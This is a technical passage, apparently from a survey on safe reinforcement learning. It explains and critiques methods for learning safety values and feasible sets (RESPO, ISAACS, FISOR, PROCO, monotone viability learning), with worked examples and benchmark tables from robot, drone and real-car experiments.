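The estimate p thus increases the weight on violations relative to reward. The increase is 0 at p = 0, 1 at p = 0.5, 9 at p = 0.9 and 99 at p = 0.99. At p = 1 the reward has no weight, and the policy only reduces violations. Because p already varies from state to state, RESPO can use a single number for λ and doesn't need the multiplier network that makes the method of Yu and colleagues prone to oscillation.

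Ganai and colleagues use V_c instead of V_h partly because minimising total cost can bring the system back to the feasible set. Random transitions provide another reason. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, so the ordinary recursion

V_c(s) = c(s) + γ E[V_c(s')]

remains exact under chance. The averaged recursion for V_h does not.

### Four learning rates

RESPO learns p by moving p(s) towards the target max{1[h(s) > 0], γ p(s')} for each observed transition. Because the indicator is binary, the average of these targets over next states equals the target computed from the average of p(s'). The factor γ makes the update a contraction, and the proof uses the same inequality as for the safety Bellman equation.

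The algorithm updates four sets of interdependent quantities, each with its own step size. The reward and cost values change fastest, followed by the policy, then p, and finally the multiplier. The step-size conditions extend those in the three-rate proof by Yu and colleagues to a fourth rate.

The estimate p has to change more slowly than the policy because it should describe a very safe policy, not the one currently being trained. Ganai and colleagues explain how errors in p correct themselves once λ is large. If p is too high at a feasible state, the policy minimises cost there, violations stop, and p falls. If p is too low at an infeasible state, trajectories from that state lead to violations, and p rises.

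Like the proof for Yu and colleagues' method, the convergence proof goes from the fastest process to the slowest, but it adds a step for p. Once the values and the policy have settled for a nearly fixed λ, p converges to that policy's discounted failure probability. The added term p/(1 − p) is never negative, so the policy is at least as safe as one trained with λ alone. As λ grows without bound, the policy approaches one that minimises cost. The policy converges with probability 1 to a local optimum of the RESPO problem, under much the same assumptions as in the earlier proof.

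The required size of λ is a practical difficulty. Ganai and colleagues derive a value above which reducing cost always takes priority over gaining reward:

λ > R / [ (1 − γ) γ^T H_Δ P_min ]

Here R is the largest reward, T is the episode length, H_Δ is the smallest difference between two cost values, and P_min is the smallest probability in the sampled trajectories. For R = 1, γ = 0.99, T = 1,000, H_Δ = 1 and P_min = 0.01, the bound is above 200 million. A multiplier of that size is too large to train a network with, so in practice p describes a policy that still trades some safety for reward.

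The learning rates also don't meet the theorem's conditions. They started at 0.001 for the values, 0.0003 for the policy, 0.0001 for p and 0.00005 for λ, and all decayed linearly to zero. The rates are in the right order, but the ratios between them stay constant instead of going to zero.

### Tests on robots and drones

Ganai and colleagues compared RESPO with seven other safe learning algorithms on six simulated tasks, with five training runs of 9 million steps each. The largest task, PointButton, has 76 observation dimensions and requires a robot to press a series of buttons while avoiding hazards, moving objects and the wrong buttons. DroneCircle, in which a drone has to fly in a circle without leaving a safety zone, is the most direct test of random dynamics because they added 5% Gaussian noise to each transition.

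RESPO's violations fell almost to zero in DroneCircle and in BallRun, where a ball must roll fast without exceeding a speed limit. A Lagrangian version of PPO earned the most reward in DroneCircle, but its cost stayed near the permitted limit. On the HalfCheetah running robot, RESPO had no violations and the highest reward of the safe methods. In PointButton, Yu and colleagues' method earned slightly more reward than RESPO but had over three times as many violations. *Feasible Actor-Critic*, which uses a multiplier network, was safe but earned little reward on both Safety Gym tasks. Its average multiplier grew to nine times RESPO's.

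The results appear mainly as training curves, which show the ranking of the methods more clearly than the margins between them. The experiments measure reward and cost but do not test whether states with p = 0.2 fail 20% of the time.

Two variants help separate the effects of φ and V_c. A version with φ that still used V_h earned fairly high rewards but always had very large costs. A version with V_c, a cost limit of zero and no φ had few violations, but its reward was close to zero because the multiplier grew too quickly. V_h also did poorly in a test on the double integrator with a binary cost, where the policy trained with V_h stayed among the lost states while RESPO returned to the feasible set. That test favours RESPO, since with a binary cost V_h equals 1 in every lost state and gives the policy no direction.

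Performance depended heavily on the learning rate of p. Ganai and colleagues tried a rate ten times larger, which made p learn faster than the policy, and one ten times smaller, which made it learn more slowly than the multiplier. Both changes cut the reward by about half and left the cost mostly the same. Another factor of ten in either direction reduced the reward to almost nothing. With a fast rate, p describes the current policy instead of a safe one, and with a slow rate, the multiplier becomes very large before p has learned which states cannot be kept safe.

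The last experiment had several constraints of different importance. Two drones had to pass through a tunnel one at a time. They had to avoid the wall (the first hard constraint), stay more than 0.5 m apart (the second hard constraint) and preferably stay within 0.8 m of each other for communication (the soft constraint). RESPO learns a separate failure probability for each hard constraint, p₁ for the wall and p₂ for the separation, and nests them. The policy minimises

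(1 − p₁) { (1 − p₂) [ −V_r + λ_s (V_s − l) + λ₂V₂ ] + p₂V₂ + λ₁V₁ } + p₁V₁

where V₁, V₂ and V_s are the cost values of the wall, separation and communication constraints, and l is the limit on the soft cost. If a wall collision is certain (p₁ = 1), only the wall cost remains. If the wall is avoidable but the drones are bound to come too close (p₁ = 0, p₂ = 1), reward and communication lose their weight, but the wall still counts.

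In the trajectories shown in the paper, the drones reached their goals without touching the wall. One drone made way for the other, they briefly came closer than 0.5 m, and they moved more than 0.8 m apart while passing through the tunnel. Under the three other methods, drones hit the wall. This shows that the nesting can enforce an order of priority, but the other methods could not rank constraints, and a few trajectories are not enough to estimate a failure rate. The drones also violated the nominally hard separation constraint when the wall left them no better option.

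### What discounting does to a small risk

Suppose a system has a 1% risk of failure at every step, forever. It will fail sooner or later, so φ = 1. The learned value solves

p = γ (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 p)

which gives p = 0.0099/0.0199 ≈ 0.50 at γ = 0.99. The next table shows the same calculation for smaller risks.

| Risk per step | φ (no time limit) | Failure within 1,000 steps | Learned p, γ = 0.99 | Learned p, γ = 0.999 |
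|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | >99.9% | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 63% | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The learned p is the probability of failure in an episode that ends with probability 1 − γ at each step, or after about 100 steps on average at γ = 0.99. Unlike the safety Bellman equation, this recursion keeps the correct sign, because p is positive exactly when φ is. But RESPO uses p to weight the reward, and a state with a 0.1% risk of failure per step keeps 91% of its reward weight, although failure is certain in the long run. The output layer for p also can't produce exactly 0, so the learned estimate can't distinguish a very small risk from none.

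The discounted number may still be more useful than φ. Over unlimited time, φ is 1 whether the risk of failure per step is 1% or one in a billion, so it cannot be used to choose the lower risk. The probability of failure within a fixed mission time would be easier to interpret than either number, but it would depend on the time remaining as well as the state.

### Assuming the worst disturbance

Probabilities are of limited use if the disturbance in the real world differs from that in training. Simulators get friction, mass and sensor noise slightly wrong, and a policy that is safe in one may fail on the physical system. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances*, treat such errors as extra forces and let an opponent choose them. If d is the disturbance, the recursion becomes

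V_h*(s) = max{ h(s), min over a of max over d of V_h*(s') }

The controller chooses its action first, and the disturbance can respond to it. The maximum over disturbances and the maximum over time can be taken in either order, so the averaging problem does not arise. In the coin example, an opponent who controls the coin always picks +2, so the first state has a value of +2 and counts as lost.

The states with V_h*(s) ≤ 0 now form the maximal robust invariant set, from which some policy stays safe against every admissible disturbance. This set is generally smaller than the ordinary largest feasible set. If a slippery road can remove up to 1 m/s² of the car's maximum 5 m/s² braking, the safest policy can guarantee only 4 m/s², and the value becomes v²/8 − d. At 12 m and 10 m/s, the value is +0.5 instead of −2, so a state that was safe with 2 m to spare is now outside the set. At that speed,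 the car must start braking 12.5 m from the wall, even when the road is dry.

Li and colleagues discount this recursion in the same way as Fisac and colleagues and prove that it is still a contraction. They solve it by policy iteration, which evaluates the current policy against its worst disturbance, switches in each state to the action with the best worst-case value, and repeats. With finitely many states and actions, the values improve each round until they reach the fixed point. When γ is below 1, that fixed point still includes the error from discounting.

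For continuous systems, three neural networks replace the exact calculation. One estimates Q_h(s, a, d), one outputs actions that lower it, and one outputs disturbances that raise it. The third network's disturbance is used in place of the exact maximum over d, so if it is not the most harmful one, the estimate of the danger is too low.

Like Yu and colleagues, Li and colleagues use a Lagrange multiplier to train a policy for reward, but they constrain it to the robust set. On classic control tasks, their algorithm had no violations against a learned opponent, whereas the other algorithms had many. Without an opponent, it performed comparably to the others despite its added caution. But a learned opponent is a weaker test than the worst disturbance that the theory allows.

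### Training against an opponent

Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022), in *ISAACS*, tested a similar scheme against a stronger opponent. They used a simulated race car with five state variables, few enough for a grid method to compute the exact safety value and the worst possible disturbance. A safe policy and a disturbance policy first played many simulated games against each other. According to a poster about the work, the researchers ranked the policies on a leaderboard by playing them against one another. Such a ranking can reveal a controller that has learned to beat only its latest opponent.

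The learned policy mostly performed well but still had some violations, so Hsu and colleagues added a filter that checks each action of the task policy before the car carries it out. The filter predicts all the positions the car could reach if the learned safe policy took over after that action, for every disturbance within the bounds. If any of these positions leads to a collision, the filter rejects the action and continues with the last plan that passed the check. With this filter, the car had no violations under the worst disturbance from the grid solution. The filter was moderately more cautious than the exact solution.

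The guarantee comes from the prediction, which requires a model of the car and a bound on the disturbance. The survey by Ganai and colleagues therefore classes ISAACS as model-based. The car model has five state variables, compared with RESPO's 76 observation dimensions.

Training two opponents together can produce the same outward spiral as training a policy and a multiplier together. *MAGICS* (2024) accounts for how the value network and the two policies affect one another's training. It proves that the procedure converges to an equilibrium if it starts close enough to one, but this local result doesn't guarantee convergence from arbitrary initial weights.

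In 2026, Rao and colleagues built JointSAC on ISAACS, giving the controller and the disturbance different learning speeds to limit the instability. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies adversarial reinforcement learning to barrier functions, which limit how fast a system may approach the failure set.

Rao and colleagues' results also show how much other methods can vary between training runs when an opponent disturbs the robot. On one HalfCheetah task, a Lagrangian version of PPO had a mean cost of 153, with a standard deviation of 341 over five runs. One run with a mean cost of about 760 and four with none would give almost exactly these numbers.

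### The price of caution

The next table gives the first state's undiscounted values in the coin example for different chances that the system ends at +2 instead of −6.

| Chance of +2 | Averaged recursion | Expected maximum | φ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1% | −1 | −0.97 | 0.01 | +2 |
| 50% | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +2 |
| 70% | −0.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 | +2 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.9 | +2 |

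The worst-case value jumps from −1 to +2 as soon as a violation becomes possible, regardless of its probability. A policy that follows it would give up any amount of reward to avoid a one-in-a-million risk. In their survey, Ganai and colleagues write that planning for the worst case can be too conservative and that random dynamics are often the more reasonable assumption.

A designer can reduce the caution by narrowing the bounds on the disturbance, but the guarantee then covers only disturbances within those bounds. Gaussian noise is unbounded. If the designer sets the bounds at three standard deviations, a single noise variable falls outside them about once in 370 steps, so a run of 1,000 steps has a 93% chance of exceeding them at least once. This doesn't necessarily cause a failure, but the guarantee no longer applies.

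Learning φ avoids this all-or-nothing choice, but it requires failures to occur in the training data. Each RESPO run trained for 9 million steps. A failure with a probability of one in 10 million per step has about a 40% chance of never occurring in such a run, and p would then stay near zero. A trained opponent searches for rare failures, provided that the simulator lets it control the disturbance. Recorded data from a physical robot doesn't allow control of disturbances such as wind, so adversarial training can be used in fewer settings than learning φ, even though neither method uses the equations of motion.

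## Estimating the feasible set from logged data

The operator of a robot, a power plant or a car may have no good simulator and may not want to run an unfinished policy on the real system. Offline reinforcement learning instead uses a log of past behaviour, without any further interaction. Each record in the log contains a state s, an action a, the reward, the cost and the next state s'. The behaviour policy, which produced the log, is usually unknown and may be a mixture of several policies, such as those of different human drivers.

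The discounted safety Bellman update takes a minimum over next actions, some of which may not appear in the log. Otherwise, the equation seems to suit this setting, since its update needs only s, a, h(s) and s' from each logged transition.

### Actions that nobody tried

A network that estimates Q_h returns values even for out-of-distribution actions, which are those the dataset does not contain in a given state. These values are guesses, and taking the minimum over actions tends to select the ones that are too low. Suppose ten actions all lead to a violation of 0.5, and the network's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The lowest of the ten estimates is on average 1.54 below the true value, or about −1.04, so a state from which every action fails looks safe. With 100 actions, the lowest estimate is on average 2.5 below the true value.

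An online learner corrects this error by trying the action, violating the constraint, and raising its estimate. An offline learner cannot try the action, and the log contains no record that would correct the estimate. The error also spreads backwards, because every state that leads to the falsely safe state inherits its low value. Taking the maximum with h(s) keeps the target from falling below h(s). In the worst case, the learned function equals h, and the estimated feasible set contains every state that does not currently violate a constraint, including that of the car 8 m from the wall at 10 m/s.

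One remedy is to take the minimum only over actions that the behaviour policy chooses with positive probability. But this requires estimating the behaviour policy, which introduces further errors. Zheng and colleagues avoid this estimate by replacing the minimum with a regression.

### A minimum obtained by regression

Their method, FISOR (feasibility-guided safe offline reinforcement learning), learns the safety values with two networks. The first, V_h, minimises the average over all logged pairs (s, a) of

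|τ − 1(u > 0)| u², with u = Q_h(s, a) − V_h(s)

Here 1(u > 0) is 1 if u is positive and 0 otherwise, and τ lies between 0.5 and 1. If the logged action is riskier than V_h(s), u is positive and the squared error has weight 1 − τ; if the action is safer, the weight is τ. At τ = 0.9, an error on a safer action therefore counts nine times as much as an equal error on a riskier one. This method is called expectile regression, and it finds an expectile where ordinary least squares would find the mean.

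The second network, Q_h, minimises the squared difference between Q_h(s, a) and the target

(1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{ h(s), V_h(s') }

This is the discounted safety Bellman equation with V_h(s') in place of the minimum over next actions. Neither loss evaluates Q_h at actions outside the logged data.

Suppose a log contains two equally frequent actions in some state, one safe with a Q_h value of −1 and one unsafe with a value of +3. The regression settles at V_h = −0.6, where the weighted errors balance. The safe action is 0.4 below this value and contributes 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and the unsafe action is 3.6 above it and contributes 0.1 × 3.6 = 0.36. The expectile has the same sign as the true minimum of −1, whereas the plain mean (τ = 0.5) is +1.

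A τ closer to 1 brings the estimate nearer to the minimum, reaching −0.96 at τ = 0.99. But the estimate then depends on the few lowest values of Q_h, including any that the network has underestimated by chance. Zheng and colleagues used τ = 0.9 for all their benchmark tasks. To protect further against underestimates, they trained two Q_h networks and used the higher output.

The idea comes from implicit Q-learning, which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine published in 2022 for ordinary rewards. Higher values are better in that setting, so the loss gives more weight to actions whose Q-values are above V, and the expectile approaches the best return among the logged actions. FISOR uses this original form for its reward values and the reversed form for its safety values. Both forms learn optimal values without training a policy at the same time.

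The separate Q_h network matters if transitions are random. An expectile fitted directly to single outcomes would be biased towards lucky ones, so a dangerous action that happened to end well would count as safe. Q_h averages over outcomes first, and the expectile is then taken only over actions. Good outcomes can still cancel bad ones in this average, as in the averaged recursion. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have difficulty with disturbances and probabilistic constraints.

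### When the safe action is rare

A true minimum ignores how often an action occurs, but an expectile does not. If the safe action in the example makes up a share p of the data, the regression gives

V_h = [ −0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) ] / [ 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) ]

This is positive when p is below 25%, so the method labels the state infeasible even though the log contains a safe action. A log from reckless drivers, who seldom brake in time, would produce many such labels. In a continuous system hardly any state occurs twice, so p refers to the actions in neighbouring states that the network treats alike.

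More generally, let the safe action have the value −m and the unsafe action the value +b. The label is correct only if

p ≥ (1 − τ)b / [ τm + (1 − τ)b ]

A larger violation or a smaller margin raises the share that the safe action needs, and a τ closer to 1 lowers it.

The error can also build up over time, because the value of the safe action contains the estimate for the next state. Suppose a system with h = −1 faces the same choice at every step. One action keeps it where it is, and the other, equally frequent in the log, has a value of +3. The true value of the state is −1. With τ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, the learned value solves

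V = 0.9(−0.01 + 0.99V) + 0.1 × 3

which gives V ≈ 2.67. The safe action would have to make up about 97% of the log for the sign to come out right. This is an extreme case, since most systems approach a hazard only occasionally and few single actions make a violation certain. The error is at least on the cautious side, so it works against the optimism that discounting brings.

### Choosing h when the log contains only costs

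Zheng and colleagues tested FISOR on DSRL, a public collection of logs from simulated robots and cars. DSRL records a cost for each step but no constraint function, so they set h = −1 if the cost was zero and h = 25 if it was positive. They report that the method worked best when the average of V_h over the data was near 0, which they could check without running a policy. They kept h = 25 for positive costs in all benchmark tasks.

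We can calculate the two effects of this number for an idealised case with deterministic transitions and no network error. Let h be −1 in safe states and M in violations, with γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.9. A state from which a violation is unavoidable in k steps has the discounted value −1 + (1 + M)γ^k, so with a larger M the value stays positive more steps before the violation. But a larger M also raises the value of unsafe actions, so the safe action must appear more often in the data. The values in the last column are for one safe action with a value of −1 and one unsafe action with a value of M.

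| M | A doomed state stays recognisable up to | Share that the safe action needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 steps | 10.0% |
| 3 | 137 steps | 25.0% |
| 10 | 238 steps | 52.6% |
| 25 | 324 steps | 73.5% |

With the benchmark setting, a state where two thirds of the logged actions are safe can still count as infeasible. The required share of safe actions is lower if the violation comes later. If it comes 100 steps after the unsafe action, that action's value is about 8.5 and the safe action must make up 49% of the logged actions.

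Both effects have the same cause. With a two-valued h, the learned function is

V_h(s) = −1 + (1 + M) w(s)

where w is 1 in a violation, 0 in a state that is safe forever, and γ^k in a state k steps before an unavoidable violation. Expectile regression preserves this relation, because stretching and shifting all its inputs stretches and shifts the result in the same way. The test V_h ≤ 0 is therefore the test w ≤ 1/(1 + M), and raising M from 1 to 25 lowers the cutoff on w from 0.5 to about 0.038. Fewer doomed states pass, and more safe states fail.

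Zero is therefore a natural boundary only if h measures something graded, such as distance. With costs alone, choosing M brings back the arbitrary cutoff that the cost value function needs. Keeping the average of V_h near 0 fixes the average of w near 0.038, but that average depends on how many dangerous states the log contains, so it is little evidence of whether the boundary is in the right place.

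### Comparison with a cost value function

Zheng and colleagues compared the learned feasible set with a reference in a small navigation task. A vehicle, described by its two position coordinates, speed and heading, had to reach a goal without hitting either of two round hazards. The constraint function was the radius of the hazards minus the distance to the nearer one. The log held 100,000 transitions, half from a trained safe policy and half from an untrained one. To build the reference, they simulated an emergency manoeuvre from each state, braking as hard as possible and turning away from the hazards, and counted the state as feasible if the vehicle did not collide.

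In the resulting maps, the set with V_h ≤ 0 was close to the reference set, while the set with V_c ≤ 0.001 left out much of the reference set. Lowering τ made the learned set smaller, as expected from the share calculation. The maps have no error rates, and the method used a graded h, which the benchmark lacks.

A further experiment on eight benchmark tasks replaced FISOR's safety value function with a cost value function and left the rest of the method unchanged. A normalised reward of 0 corresponds to the lowest return in the log and 1 to the highest. The normalised cost is an episode's total cost divided by the benchmark's limit, and a value of at most 1 counts as safe.

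| Task | Reward, cost value → safety value | Normalised cost, cost value → safety value |
|---|---|---|
| CarRun | −0.33 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.14 |
| DroneCircle | −0.21 → 0.48 | 0.26 → 0.00 |
| DroneRun | −0.11 → 0.30 | 5.12 → 0.55 |
| CarCircle | 0.01 → 0.40 | 2.16 → 0.11 |
| BallCircle | 0.02 → 0.34 | 0.81 → 0.00 |
| AntCircle | 0.00 → 0.20 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| AntRun | 0.30 → 0.45 | 0.44 → 0.03 |
| BallRun | 0.08 → 0.18 | 0.14 → 0.00 |

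The safety value function earned more reward on every task. On CarRun, the version with the cost value function was perfectly safe but earned less than the worst trajectory in the log. This fits Zheng and colleagues' explanation that errors in V_c make too many states look infeasible, so the policy becomes too cautious. Excessive caution does not explain the results on DroneRun and CarCircle, where the version with the cost value function exceeded the violation limit.

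The graded distance cannot explain the advantage either, since h had only two values in these tasks. V_h therefore depends only on the first violation here, whereas V_c adds up all future violations. The two functions also differ in scale and cutoff. The table contains only one version of V_c, so it is unclear how much a better cutoff would have reduced the advantage.

FISOR also stayed within the limit when Zheng and colleagues kept only half or a tenth of the data, though its violations rose a little. The competing methods they retrained all failed with a tenth of the data.

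### Logs with few or no violations

A smaller log of this kind still contains violations, but a careful operator's log may contain none. If a person stops a robot shortly before every collision, the last recorded states look harmless, although the robot would have crashed without the intervention. If h = −1 in every record, the constant V_h = −1 solves the Bellman equation exactly, so every state counts as feasible.

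Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, deal with this case by generating the missing violations. Their method, PROCO, works as follows:

1. A language model receives a description of the state variables and of the constraint, and writes a cost function that is stricter than the constraint. The function must flag every violation in a small set of at most 100 recorded ones, and the share of safe records that it flags must lie within a chosen range. If it fails, the language model gets the test results and tries again.
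2. Several networks learn from the log to predict the next state.
3. Starting from logged states, the current policy acts for a few steps in this learned model, with noise added to its actions. PROCO keeps only the runs that reach a state which the cost function flags.
4. The two value networks of FISOR train on the log and the generated runs together. For a generated transition, the target uses the highest V_h among the next states that the networks predict.

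The policy and the reward values are still trained only on the logged data. In a test that also trained them on generated runs, the policy stayed safe but earned much less reward.

The stricter cost function compensates for errors in the learned model. These errors accumulate with every simulated step, and a wider danger zone lets a doomed state reach it in fewer steps. Xue and colleagues derive a lower bound on the safety value of a doomed state, in which the term for model error grows with the number of steps. Consistent with this, longer runs in the experiments made little difference in tasks that limit a robot's speed, where the model was fairly accurate, but made policies less safe in navigation tasks, where it was less accurate.

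They removed all violations from the logs of 17 simulated tasks, except for 100 per task that they kept to test the cost function. They then trained FISOR and two other offline safety methods, CAPS and LSPC, with and without PROCO.

| Base method | Safe tasks of 17, without → with | Mean cost | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0 → 15 | 10.70 → 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.14 |
| CAPS | 1 → 12 | 4.96 → 0.69 | 0.38 → 0.11 |
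| LSPC | 2 → 8 | 6.99 → 1.44 | 0.38 → 0.19 |

When the log contained no violations, FISOR exceeded the limit on every task. With PROCO, it stayed within the limit on most tasks but lost over two thirds of its reward. On the four button-pressing tasks, its reward was between −0.03 and 0.08, so some of the added safety came from doing very little.

Xue and colleagues prove that PROCO never reclassifies an infeasible logged state as feasible, and conclude that PROCO cannot make a method less safe by underestimating the danger. The theorem covers only the values of logged states, not which states the trained policy will visit. On the Walker2d task, which limits the speed of a two-legged robot, adding PROCO raised the safety cost of LSPC from 0.00 to 2.08 and that of CAPS from 0.39 to 2.83.

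The accuracy of the estimated feasible set is also uncertain. PROCO's labels mostly agreed with those of a FISOR version that had learned from many violations, and PROCO almost never labeled a state safe that this FISOR version labeled unsafe. But the FISOR labels are also learned estimates, so both could be wrong about the same states.

PROCO's cost function also depends on the language model and on state variables whose meaning can be described in words. GPT o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave similar results, but DeepSeek R1 led to less safe policies. Policies were also less safe when Xue and colleagues skipped the tests on recorded data, so PROCO still seems to need a handful of real violations. If the log contains all its original violations, PROCO still lowers the cost but also reduces reward, and FISOR alone may be better.

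### Nested sets with yes-or-no labels

FISOR and PROCO both use the sign of a fitted value to determine whether a state is in the feasible set. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, learn the set directly. Let K₀ be the set of states that violate no constraint, and let K_{k+1} be the set of states in K_k from which some action leads back into K_k. Then K_k contains the states from which the system can avoid a violation for the next k steps. These sets shrink as k grows, and their intersection is the largest feasible set, provided that K₀ is closed, the set of actions is closed and bounded, and transitions are continuous in state and action.

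For each k, the method trains a network on the log to predict whether a state belongs to K_k. A transition gets the label 1 if it causes no violation and ends in K_{k-1}, and 0 otherwise. The network therefore estimates the share of logged actions in a state that get the label 1, and the method includes the state in K_k if this share is at least 10%. Training again gives extra weight to safe actions, with τ = 0.995, but a later correction removes this weight from the estimate, so the 10% threshold still refers to the share of logged actions. The method also includes any logged state that is followed in the log by k steps without a violation.

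A 10% share is much easier to meet than the 73.5% needed in the idealised FISOR case. The yes-or-no labels also prevent small errors from building up, because a state that passes the threshold counts as fully safe in the next round. In the earlier example with the same choice at every step, half of the logged actions are safe, so the state passes every round, whereas the expectile gave it a value of +2.67.

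For deterministic transitions, Wang and Zhang prove that the method removes every doomed state if no estimated share exceeds the true one by 0.1 or more. If the estimates are also never more than ε too low, the method keeps every state from which a share of at least 0.1 + ε of the logged actions stays within a safe set. But these bounds must hold in every round and at every state still in the set, which can't be checked from a log. A state removed by mistake is never restored, and its removal can cause the states that lead to it to be removed too.

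When transitions are random, the estimated share reflects both safe actions and lucky outcomes. A state where every action leads to failure 90% of the time would pass the 10% threshold in a single round.

The number of rounds also limits how far ahead the method can detect an unavoidable violation. Training on the benchmark stopped after at most 100 rounds, so a state with an unavoidable violation 150 steps ahead would stay in the set. In the idealised calculation, FISOR detects unavoidable violations up to 324 steps ahead. The rounds can end earlier if the set hardly shrinks for a while, and the method could then miss a hazard that develops slowly.

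Wang and Zhang measured accuracy against a reference set, which they computed on a grid for a Dubins car that had to avoid a round obstacle. Their method and FISOR learned from the same 200,000 logged transitions. A third method used the known equations of motion and an operator with exact signs, like the one El-Hajj and colleagues proposed. Overlap is the number of states in both the learned set and the reference set, divided by the number in at least one of them. The results are averages over three training runs.

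| Method | Overlap | Unsafe states called safe | Safe states called unsafe | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone viability learning | 99.3% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
| Exact-sign operator with known equations | 99.1% | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |
| FISOR | 94.5% | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |

FISOR's only errors were to classify safe states as unsafe. Discounting biases the estimate in the opposite direction, so these errors probably arose because riskier actions in the log raised the expectile. The other two methods both classified some unsafe states as safe, which is a worse error for a safety method.

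The test is easy in that the car hits the obstacle within about ten steps once it can no longer avoid it. Consistent with this, the accuracy of monotone viability learning levelled off after about ten rounds. The result therefore doesn't show how the methods compare when a violation is hundreds of steps away.

Wang and Zhang also tested complete policies on 17 DSRL tasks. They trained a policy to imitate the top fifth, by return, of the trajectories with a total cost of at most 10. Before the policy acts, another network estimates the probability that the action keeps the system in the learned set. If the probability is below 0.99, the policy instead takes the action with the lowest predicted cost among ten candidates.

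This policy met the cost limit on every task. On eight robot tasks, it had a mean cost of 0.04 and a mean reward of 0.56, compared with 0.17 and 0.43 for FISOR. On nine driving tasks, it had a mean cost of 0.03 and a mean reward of 0.58, compared with 0.38 and 0.40 for FISOR, which exceeded the limit on one of these tasks. The limit here was 10 per episode, twice what Zheng and colleagues used for the same tasks.

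The learned set accounts for only part of this success. On the robot tasks, the imitating policy without any check earned the most reward and had a mean cost close to the limit, so much of the success came from selecting good trajectories. Adding the check lowered the cost further but lost some reward. In another experiment, learning the set from a quarter of the data barely changed results on three tasks, but the imitating policy and the cost predictor were still trained on the full log.

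### A real car on a slippery road

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the reversed expectile to data from a real car. Five professional drivers made more than 300 runs towards a stationary obstacle at varying speeds and distances. Mirroring and shifting the recordings produced about 4.4 million transitions, which are far from independent because they all come from the same few hundred manoeuvres.

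A car that swerves on a slippery road can miss the obstacle and still spin, so the constraint function combines two quantities. One is the overlap between the rectangles that represent the car and the obstacle, which is negative when there is a gap. The other is positive when the car's sideways and turning motion becomes unstable. Jiang and colleagues scaled both to a similar size and took a smooth maximum of the two. Unlike the benchmark's two-valued h, this function is graded, so its zero level has a physical meaning.

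They trained V_h and Q_h with the same two losses as FISOR, with γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.8, and gave more weight to states near the estimated boundary. The lower τ makes the estimate more cautious. In the example with values of −1 and +3, the safe action would have to make up 43% of the logged actions, instead of 25%, for the state to be classed as feasible.

The theory in the paper includes a worst-case disturbance, but the training target uses the logged next state, so the learned set accounts only for disturbances that occurred in the recorded runs. The six state variables are the car's forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate, and the relative position and direction of the obstacle. They don't include road friction, so the set can apply only to surfaces like those in the data.

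Jiang and colleagues show the learned set only in two-dimensional slices. The slices look plausible, since the unsafe region in front of the obstacle grows longer as the speed rises from 10 to 15 m/s, for instance. But Jiang and colleagues do not compare the set with a numerical solution, although they had a model of the car and six variables are just within reach of grid methods. A coarse grid with 30 points per axis would have 729 million points, or about 6 gigabytes for one copy of V.

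They then trained a steering policy in simulation, using a cost computed from V_h. The cost is zero when V_h is at most zero and rises to 1 as V_h grows. The policy had to keep the expected sum of these costs below a positive limit, so the hard constraint in the theory became a soft one in training. For comparison, they trained a second policy whose cost used the current value of h instead of V_h.

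Over ten random seeds, both policies always avoided the obstacle. The policy with V_h also returned to its lane and reached the target every time, while the policy with h did so in 70% of runs. If each seed is one run, this is ten successes against seven. Even if both policies were equally good, there would be about a 10% chance that all three failures came from the policy with h.

The researchers finally ran the trained policy on the car at about 15 m/s, on a low-friction surface with electronic stability control off. They report one comparison with a controller that plans a path and uses a model to track it. The learned policy reached a peak sideways speed of 0.67 m/s, compared with 1.24 m/s for the planner, and a peak turning rate of 15.5 degrees per second, compared with 32.1. It steered less sharply and kept slightly more distance from the obstacle.

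The learned policy did better on these measurements, but they come from a single reported comparison, which is not enough to estimate a failure rate. The highest V_h during the manoeuvre was −0.031 for the learned policy and −0.022 for the planner. Both values are so close to zero that a small error in the learned V_h could change their sign.

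## Diffusion policies weighted by feasibility

In its last stage, FISOR trains a policy to choose actions, using the learned V_h and Q_h to classify states and actions. Zheng and colleagues want this policy to earn reward in feasible states and limit violations in infeasible ones. In both cases it should stay close to the behaviour policy π_β, because value estimates are unreliable for actions outside the logged data.

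Both goals use advantages, which compare an action with the value of its state:

A_r(s, a) = Q_r(s, a) − V_r(s),  A_h(s, a) = Q_h(s, a) − V_h(s)

An action with a positive A_r earns more than V_r(s), and one with a negative A_h is safer than V_h(s).

### Deriving the weights

In a feasible state, the policy π should maximise the average A_r while choosing only actions with Q_h ≤ 0 and keeping its Kullback-Leibler divergence from π_β within a limit ε. This divergence is the average of log(π/π_β) over actions drawn from π. It is zero if the two policies are the same and infinite if π chooses an action that π_β never takes.

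The solution takes three steps:

1. Put a price μ on the divergence and a multiplier λ on the condition that probabilities sum to 1. Over the permitted actions, the policy then maximises the sum of π(a|s) [A_r(s, a) − μ log(π(a|s)/π_β(a|s))], minus λ times the excess of the total probability over 1.
2. Set the derivative with respect to each π(a|s) to zero. This gives A_r − μ log(π/π_β) − μ − λ = 0.
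3. Solve for π. The terms μ and λ are the same for every action in the state, so π is proportional to π_β exp(A_r/μ).

(The derivative printed in the paper has the logarithms with the opposite signs, apparently a slip, since the final formula is correct.) In an infeasible state the same steps apply with −A_h in place of A_r and without the restriction on Q_h. With α₁ and α₂ for the inverse prices, the policy is

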